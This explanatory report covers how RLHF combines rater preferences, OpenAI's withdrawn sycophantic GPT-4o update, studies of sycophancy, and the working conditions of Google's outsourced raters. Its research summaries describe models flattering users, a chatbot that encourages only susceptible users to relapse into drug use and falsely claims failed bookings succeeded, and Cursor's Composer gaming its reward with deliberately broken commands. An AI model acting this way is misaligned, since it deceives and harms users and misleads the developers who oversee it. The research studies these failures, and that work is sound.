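The exponential result comes from a case with three answers. Most people love the first, get a little from the second and nothing from the third, while a tiny minority wants only the third. Almost all comparisons involve the first answer. Because of the minority, the third beats the first slightly more often than the second does, so the reward model scores the third above the second. If the starting model almost never gives the first answer, the limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point keeps that answer rare. Training then favors the third answer over the second, even though the third helps almost nobody.

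These are worst cases, and their populations are artificial. They show what a developer can't rule out from comparisons alone, not what usually happens.

### Modelling the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affected the ratings.

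The researchers tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters were asked to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The data given to the reward models didn't show which instruction applied to which comparison. Each model then scored pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs. The best version of the new method did worse, at 32.1%, when it used the average of each distribution. When it used the bottom end, the figure fell to 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

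Using the bottom end of the distribution means avoiding any answer that some raters may have strong reasons to reject. That makes sense for suicide risk, but applying it to matters of taste would make a chatbot bland. The disagreement in this test also came from two known instructions, not from people with different values. And a wide distribution can't show whether the dissenters are mistaken or, unless their votes reveal it, how much they care.

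### Separate models for different groups

A chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If half of all users benefit only from one answer and half only from another, any policy that treats all users alike has an average benefit of 0.5, while giving each half the answer that helps them raises the average to 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that the developer names in advance. The groups may overlap, so one user can count as both a parent and a nurse. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most D, and it approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer. The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning,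 which means the best single policy for that group would have been 8% better than what its members got, instead of 28%.

To measure the preferences of a group that makes up 1% of users as precisely as those of the whole population, a developer has to collect about a hundred times as many comparisons. The developer also has to know which groups matter, and national or demographic labels leave much of the variation between raters unexplained. It is also difficult to discover the groups from the votes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

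If each group of expert raters has its own model, it isn't clear which one a user should get. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis hotline could give more weight to psychiatrists whose outlook suits its work. This doesn't work for a general chatbot, because its next user could be curious or in danger.

### Choosing a voting rule openly

Standard RLHF combines raters' preferences with a voting rule called the Borda count, whether or not developers realise it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that this rule favours consensus options and may average out rare but important preferences. The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport what they want.

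*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes how reweighting Bradley-Terry training can make the ranking follow majority preferences and respect unanimous ones. In the three-answer example, the reweighted training would put A first whichever version of C the developer added. This makes the outcome more predictable, but A still has the lower average benefit. Nash learning would choose A too. A voting rule can't account for how strongly raters prefer an answer if the votes don't record it.

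Raters could provide that information by saying how much better one answer is, or by scoring each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained on numerical benefits would converge on the average, but the numbers would have to mean the same thing for everyone. Scores mix strength of preference with each rater's strictness, so when C gives an answer 2 for boundaries and A gives it 4, the gap doesn't measure how much more C thinks a patient would lose. Subtracting each rater's average score would remove a constant difference in strictness, but it would also remove a rater's real belief that most of the answers are inadequate.

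Jafari and colleagues would rather preserve the disagreement. They recommend that experts state their outlook before rating, that developers store scores by outlook, and that serious disagreement about an answer lead to more cautious behaviour or human review. For a chatbot that talks to suicidal users, this is more useful than an average because nobody has to decide first which psychiatrist is right.

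Studying disagreement requires several ratings of the same answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that with three raters, a two-to-one split may mean only that one of them misread the text. PRISM and the Anthropic dataset have one rater per prompt, so they can't show disagreement about a particular answer. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for 2,582 of its prompts.

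## User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users rate chatbots too, and unlike paid raters or experts, they judge answers to their own questions, often about their own lives. Someone who asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding probably hopes to hear that he was. If a developer trains a model on approval like his, the model may become more *sycophantic*, meaning it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users so heavily.

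### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, the longer of which, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see from early use that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

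Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. More seriously, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, by OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI had trained the update with several rewards, covering whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, and whether they followed its published rules for model behaviour. It then added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used its memory of a user's earlier chats, and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

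### Three checks before launch

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | The impressions of staff who spent time talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

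OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with malicious users. The company therefore had to choose between trusting good metrics and heeding a few uneasy employees. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new model had trained on. If users tend to reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in such a test. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 about this overlap between training and testing.

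*The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and published a less favourable account, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. In the A/B tests, a version labelled "HH" internally won because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried it, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway.

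This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim in its post that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to the newspaper's sources, the experts identified the problem and managers overruled them, whereas in OpenAI's account the experts noticed a problem without naming it as sycophancy. In both accounts, the people responsible for judging the model's behaviour had doubts, and the company gave more weight to user data.

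OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. In its shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it added that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between personalities. OpenAI also addressed sycophancy in training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, notes that the GPT-5 system card documents a reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

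### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI knows that it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that the updated model was more sycophantic, and that its tests missed this, but it only suspects that the added reward caused the sycophancy. In its shorter post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", an explanation that the commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called "paper thin". In its longer post, OpenAI is more specific but also more careful. It says, as an early assessment, that each of the changes "may have played a part" and that it believes they jointly weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

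A calculation with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the older rewards, but 2 points lower on predicted thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. The flattering answer takes the lead once the weight on thumbs ratings passes one third, even though the older rewards haven't changed. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

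The direct way to find the cause would be to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measure each version's sycophancy. Neither post reports such a test. OpenAI was even more cautious about the role of memory, which it had seen worsen sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The episode is good evidence that user approval can hide a problem from a developer, but experiments provide better evidence on whether training on approval causes flattery.

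### How often raters prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had already examined what paid raters reward. They took 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then used these features to predict which reply the rater had chosen, and were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

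Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 rated a reply that persuasively agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated corrections that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without web access also tended to choose explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

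The comparison favored agreement, because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. But the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make their ratings more reliable. A user's rating of a correction to his own mistake might well be less reliable.

Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and tailored its feedback on a text more closely to whether the user liked the text. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only source of sycophancy.

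### When training increases agreement

Why would the same kind of training increase sycophancy in one case and reduce it in another? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition that decides it. Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, let r be the answer's reward, and let β measure how hard training pursues the reward (it is the inverse of the strength of the KL penalty). If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and drift, then

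change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the answers that the starting model would give, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over those answers. Training makes the model agree more if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than its correcting ones. When β is small, so that training changes the model only slightly, this amounts to comparing average rewards.

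Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 20% of the time and every endorsement scores half a point more than every correction. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7, which raises the rate to 40%. The same reward would raise a starting rate of 0.1% to less than 0.3%, so training adds little sycophancy when the starting model reliably gets the facts right.

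Harder training can make agreement rise where lighter training would make it fall. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with the user and half correct the user. All corrections score 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, a charming one, scores 4, so agreeing answers average only 0.4. With β = 0.1, agreement falls slightly, from 50% to 49%. With β = 1, it rises to 70%, because the exponential gives the rare charming answer far more weight. A developer who compared only the average rewards would expect agreement to fall in both cases.

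The reward gap comes from the raters. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes their choices, gentle training increases agreement when the average of

ln(P / (1 − P))

is above zero, where P is the chance that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one and the average runs over all such pairs. This differs from asking which side wins more pairs. If an agreeing answer beats nine clumsy corrections 55% of the time each but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time, the average is about −0.28, and the reward favours correction. A few very good corrections in the data can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

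To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more frequent on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, and less frequent on the rest. This fits the mixed results from Claude 2, where the overall effect would depend on the mix of prompts.

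The theory also gives a reason to treat users' ratings differently from third parties'. Raters may reward agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. The second cause should be strongest when users rate responses to their own prompts, as they do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on these ratings leads to more sycophantic models than training on ratings by independent people. Nobody has yet tested this by training models on both kinds of ratings.

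Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example with the half-point gap, a penalty of half a point would hold endorsement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of stopping training from increasing agreement. But the developer needs to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, even when an answer implies it only by omission. The penalty also doesn't reduce sycophancy already in the starting model. The researchers did not train a model with the penalty.

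### Models that single out susceptible users

Flattery is only one way to win a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on those with especially good or bad feedback, then collected new ones, much as a company might with a live product.

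In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to drugs, and gave it good feedback if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Lang and colleagues described this kind of hidden failure, and here a model learned to hide one from training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

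Realistically, not every therapy user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers made only 2% of users susceptible and had the other 98% reward good advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement almost only to them. In the main version, those descriptions hinted that the user was gullible, which made susceptible users easy to identify, but the result held without such hints.

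A developer could easily miss this. If a model behaves badly with 2% of users and normally with everyone else, the overall rate of bad behaviour rises by at most two percentage points. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, including those of Sharma and colleagues, the model trained with 2% susceptible users looked no different from the original.

The remedies had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful therapy advice but improved the test scores. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

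No real person took part, and a small language model is a poor stand-in for someone in distress. Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users give feedback like this. They also explain that paid raters are harder to exploit because a model normally knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages, however, reveal a lot about the user, and a memory of past chats would reveal more.

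### People who rate flattering advice highly

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about real people. It first compared advice from 11 models with advice from humans, including replies on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. One writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take it home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable", The Decoder reports.

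On general requests for advice, the paper reports that the models' rate of endorsing the user's actions was 48% higher than people's. A chart labels this as the difference from the human rate of 39%. The models endorsed the user's actions about 87% of the time if the difference is in percentage points, or about 58% if it is a relative increase.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those who talked to the flattering version rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

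In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. Flattery again raised the ratings, by up to 15%. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint included the live chat experiment and one of these two. In the one added later, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery affected their judgment just as much, so a warning label is unlikely to help.

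The chatbots in these experiments either endorsed the user or disapproved, with no neutral version. The difference in ratings could come from people liking flattery, disliking criticism, or both. Either way, the flattering answer scores higher, so the effect is the same for a developer training on ratings. A more serious limit is that nobody judged who was at fault in the live-chat conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The researchers also measured intentions just after the chat and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

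Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. A user who sees it that way and clicks thumbs-up believes he is rewarding good advice, not flattery. Any harm to his relationship comes after he has rated the response.

### Sycophancy in current models

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case, but milder sycophancy is still normal. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the supporting and opposing considerations in each model's first reply. All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and all tended to agree with people and flatter them. The models showed no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

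A supportive answer may be right, so a surplus of supporting points doesn't prove that a model is at fault. Another language model also did the counting, and the replies came through developers' programming interfaces, where they can differ from what users see in a chat app. The comparison between models is more informative. The researchers' main experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which were on average more sycophantic than 73.5% of the other models.

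Definitions of sycophancy also vary. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring it in the literature. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. They also objected that researchers had not examined how people perceive the answers, which the experiments with real conflicts partly address.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every model with further training did so. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training includes imitating example answers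 as well as training on preferences, so ratings may be only part of the cause. The researchers also found that another kind of sycophancy has a different origin, so better ratings alone might not remove it.

### Judgments inferred from behaviour

A thumbs-up is an explicit rating, because the user means to judge the answer. Developers can also infer judgments from what users do, such as accepting a suggestion, deleting it or coming back the next day. OpenAI added thumb ratings to the training reward, but its A/B tests also measured usage, and according to the newspaper, OpenAI based the launch decision on how many users returned. Behaviour gives a developer data on everyone, including the many people who never click a thumb, but the developer has to guess what it means, because a user may return to a chatbot that solved a problem or one that told him he was right.

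The coding company Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of training on behaviour. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple version worth 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

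0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when it expects at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward is more complicated, but it had the intended effect. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that programmers accepted rose by 28%. These figures imply about as many accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

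Accepting a line of code is a fairly clear signal, but longer work is harder to judge, and Cursor ran into trouble with it. Its Composer model edits whole projects and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for regressions. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

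Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. The model also began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward.

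Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also easier to catch, because real users want their work done and are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. This applies to failures that users notice quickly, such as a broken command. A security flaw may go unnoticed for months, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment accepted wrong programs after testing them for several minutes, and many of Cursor's users may spend less time checking.

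Whether an edit stays in the code is a better signal than whether the user accepted it, because the user has had more time to find faults. Cursor expects its agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result, so it would get fewer judgments, each on a finished piece of work. There is no equivalent signal for a chatbot that gives personal advice, because OpenAI can see whether a user comes back but not whether the advice helped him, for example, to reconcile with his sister.

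## Google's outsourced raters: pay, time limits and quality checks

A developer can train the raters it pays and test whether they are paying attention, which it can't do with its users. Google buys much of its rating work from other companies. In 2025, reporters and a union described the working conditions of people who rated Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Many of these raters worked through GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. Raters said they were pressured to hurry and given tasks on subjects they didn't know.

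Similar complaints had appeared two years earlier. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that people at the contractors Appen and Accenture reviewed answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, at great speed for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

### Employers and pay

Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023, recruiting writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees. GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), a summary of a WIRED investigation. To recruit fast enough, GlobalLogic used other staffing firms. Its own super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work.

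Tangermann reports in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* that The Guardian found hourly wages of $16 to $21. The two investigations may have covered different groups of raters.

Google says that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employ the raters and are responsible for their working conditions. Google also says it audits suppliers against a code of conduct. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that GlobalLogic declined to comment on the WIRED findings.

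### Five minutes to check the facts

The most detailed evidence on time limits comes from two organisations with a stake in the subject. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. AWU-CWA was trying to organise GlobalLogic's raters, and TechEquity campaigns on working conditions in technology. In the introduction to their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, they told participants that one goal was to help organisations "working to build worker power".

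The Alphabet Workers Union tested its survey questions on its own members, then recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks. Unhappy workers were probably more likely to answer. The respondents also worked for 28 different vendors, so the percentages don't describe GlobalLogic in particular. Some of the headline figures count more people than their wording suggests. The union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) announced that 87% regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for, but that figure includes everyone who didn't answer "never". Forty-six percent said it happened at least several times a week.

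One rater on Google projects, employed by the GlobalLogic subcontractor Digitive, checked facts all day with five minutes for each task. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study had about 20 minutes of online research per question and still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. Those questions were chosen to be hard, so many of the Digitive rater's tasks may have been easier. But five minutes is little time to check an answer that contains several claims.

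Vendors call these limits average estimated times. Of the 69% of respondents who had them, more than half said the limits were often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at another vendor, Telus, described having five minutes to review a YouTube video that could last three hours, and said that anyone who takes ten minutes gets paid for five. At $14 an hour, a wage that Telus workers reported, taking ten minutes cuts the real wage to $7 an hour.

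Competition between vendors can tighten the time limits further. Another Digitive worker recalled a manager telling raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company hadn't yet won the project. If a vendor wins work by promising speed, the developer may never learn how much less accurate the ratings are as a result.

### Questions outside a rater's field

Until December 2024, contractors rating Gemini were told to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. Google then stopped letting them skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge and told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", as Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) reports. They also had to note that they lacked the relevant knowledge.

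According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, contractors could no longer skip a task unless information such as the prompt or response was missing, or the task contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone with more expertise. The Guardian later spoke to a rater who had worked under time pressure on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

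Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and a person with no medical training can indeed tell whether an answer about a heart drug is clear. But if the rater has to give an overall score or choose between two answers, clarity will decide the result even when the clearer answer has the wrong dose. Hosking and colleagues found that raters notice fewer errors when an answer sounds confident, even if they have been told to look for them. Having raters note when they lack the relevant knowledge could limit the damage if Google then disregards their judgments of accuracy, but the reports don't establish how it uses these notes.

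Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that, in aggregate, they help measure how well its systems work. The first claim can't be true of all human judgments of Gemini, because Google's documents list human-preference data among the training material for Gemini 3. GlobalLogic's ratings may not have been part of that data, but its raters also edited and rewrote Gemini's responses, and developers often use such corrected answers for training.

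Even if Google used the ratings only for measurement, errors in them would matter, because a developer that relies on bad ratings may release a worse model or miss a fault it would otherwise have fixed.

### Shifting instructions, dismissals and an automatic rater

Raters told the Guardian that guidelines changed rapidly. In the union's survey, a fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover many of the responses that came up.

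The 97% target is hard to interpret without knowing who decided the right answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time on preference comparisons. On tasks like those, a rater could not expect to match an independent colleague's choices 97% of the time. Raters facing such a target would score higher by guessing what the checker wants than by giving their own judgment.

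They also had reason to keep quiet about bad instructions. In February 2025 the union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, reports the union's claim that GlobalLogic barred raters from discussing pay on its internal forums and fired Ricardo Levario, a team lead, for raising the subject. In a recording the union supplied, a manager encouraged staff to share memes but not content that "feels negative" to others. A rater who believes a colleague was fired for discussing pay may also hesitate to report that a guideline makes no sense.

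In August 2025, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning. Some said the layoffs were punishment for protests over pay and conditions. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked for a reason and was told only that the project was ramping down. The reports don't establish the reason, and both explanations could be partly true.

Internal documents that WIRED saw suggest that GlobalLogic would also need fewer people because it was developing an AI system to do the rating automatically. Some raters believed they were training their own replacement. A system trained on ratings done in five minutes would learn whatever shortcuts the raters took. If the developer then tested it against more ratings of the same kind, answers based on those shortcuts would count as correct.

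### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Google also bought ratings and other training data from Scale AI, whose "Bulba Experts" programme for Google was supposed to use experts in relevant fields. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine, which cover a period between March 2023 and April 2024. According to the documents, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, incorrect information and text written by ChatGPT.

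The contributors worked through Outlier and Remotasks, two platforms that Scale owned. A former manager who reviewed submissions said that customers asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled another team at Scale assigning 800 spammers to the project at once. Some contributors got paid for submitting nonsense, and some who were caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Scale's countermeasures included blocking entire countries, including Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would also have shut out honest contributors.

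Scale called the story inaccurate and said that it had "clear safeguards" to catch and remove spam before delivery. We can't tell from the documents which account is right. A memo about removing spam shows that Scale had a spam problem and was trying to fix it, but not how much spam was still delivered. Google is best placed to know, because it could have compared the delivered work with its own experts' judgments, but none of the reports gives the results of such a comparison.

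Poor incentives can produce both the problem at GlobalLogic, where raters wanted more time to be careful, and the problem at Scale, where spammers didn't try. A former worker on Scale's Outlier platform told the union's researchers that a task expired without pay if it took longer than the maximum time. So a slow, careful worker could earn nothing on Scale's platforms, even though fast spammers were paid.

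### When is it worth a rater's while to be careful?

Economists study this situation with *principal-agent models*. The principal (here, a company) pays an agent (a rater) whose effort it can't see, and it has to choose a payment scheme that makes the effort worthwhile. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, apply the idea to preference comparisons. In their model, a rater does a share η of the tasks carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The company checks some tasks, and the chance of passing a check is

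(1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how well a check distinguishes careful raters from raters who guess. If c is 1, a rater who is always careful always passes. If c is 0, careful raters pass no more often than raters who flip a coin.

Suppose care costs a rater 50 cents more per task, which is about two minutes of unpaid work at $14 an hour, and the company checks 5% of tasks. If a careless rater fails every check and a careful one passes every check, the expected penalty for carelessness is 5% of the penalty for a failed check. It exceeds 50 cents only if the penalty exceeds $10. More generally, a rater who cares only about average earnings will be careful if

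penalty > cost of care / (share checked × difference in pass rates)

where the last term is the careful rater's pass rate minus the careless rater's.

| Kind of check | Careful rater passes | Careless rater passes | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches all careless work | 100% | 0% | $10 |
| Comparison with one certain answer | 100% | 50% | $20 |
| Ordinary comparison, judged by a second rater | 72.6% | 50% | $44 |

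The second row is higher because a rater who flips a coin still picks the right answer half the time. The third row uses the agreement rate among InstructGPT labelers and shows that ordinary comparisons work badly as checks. A careful rater would fail 27.4% of these checks and lose an average of 61 cents per task, about half the $1.17 that a five-minute task pays at $14 an hour. No vendor could fine raters $44 for failing a check on a task that pays about a dollar.

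Vendors can instead threaten to withhold future work, which is worth far more than one task. In the union's survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid while suspended. But the threat encourages care only if raters can keep their jobs by being careful. Only 14% of respondents found their employer's standards completely clear. Raters who expect to lose the job anyway have less to lose by hurrying, and a vendor that dismisses people for being slow makes it riskier to be careful.

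The company could also pay the rater for the two extra minutes. Under the formula, this would remove much of the 50-cent cost, so a far smaller penalty would be enough. The company would then need to stop people from claiming time they hadn't spent, which may be easier than judging whether they thought about a comparison.

### How many checks a company needs

Liu and colleagues calculated how many tasks an expert would have to check to distinguish a fully careful rater from one who often guesses. On three of four public preference datasets, the expert needed 100 to 500 checks per rater to reduce the chance of a misjudgment to a reasonable level. The fourth required far fewer because one answer in each pair was usually clearly better. These figures are optimistic because they assume the expert knows how people in general would split on every pair.

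So many checks are needed because a rater who sometimes guesses agrees with the expert almost as often as a careful one. If a fully careful rater agrees 72.6% of the time, a rater who guesses on a fifth of tasks will agree 68.1% of the time. With a pass mark halfway between those rates, the company would misjudge either rater about 31% of the time after 100 checks and about 13% of the time after 500. Liu and colleagues point out that a company able to pay experts for hundreds of checks per rater could hire the experts to do the rating instead.

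They propose giving raters some of the same tasks twice and counting how often they repeat their choice. This avoids penalising someone for honestly disagreeing with an expert. If careful raters repeat their choice 99% of the time, as Liu and colleagues assume in their simulations, a rater who guesses on a fifth of tasks will repeat theirs 89% of the time. With 100 repeated tasks and a pass mark of 95, that rater would pass only about 3.5% of the time, and a careful rater would almost never fail.

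The method depends heavily on the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who spends two seconds per task and always picks the longer answer passes every time, and so does one who remembers the earlier choice. Repeated tasks can therefore catch random clicking but not the systematic biases that do the most damage to a reward model.

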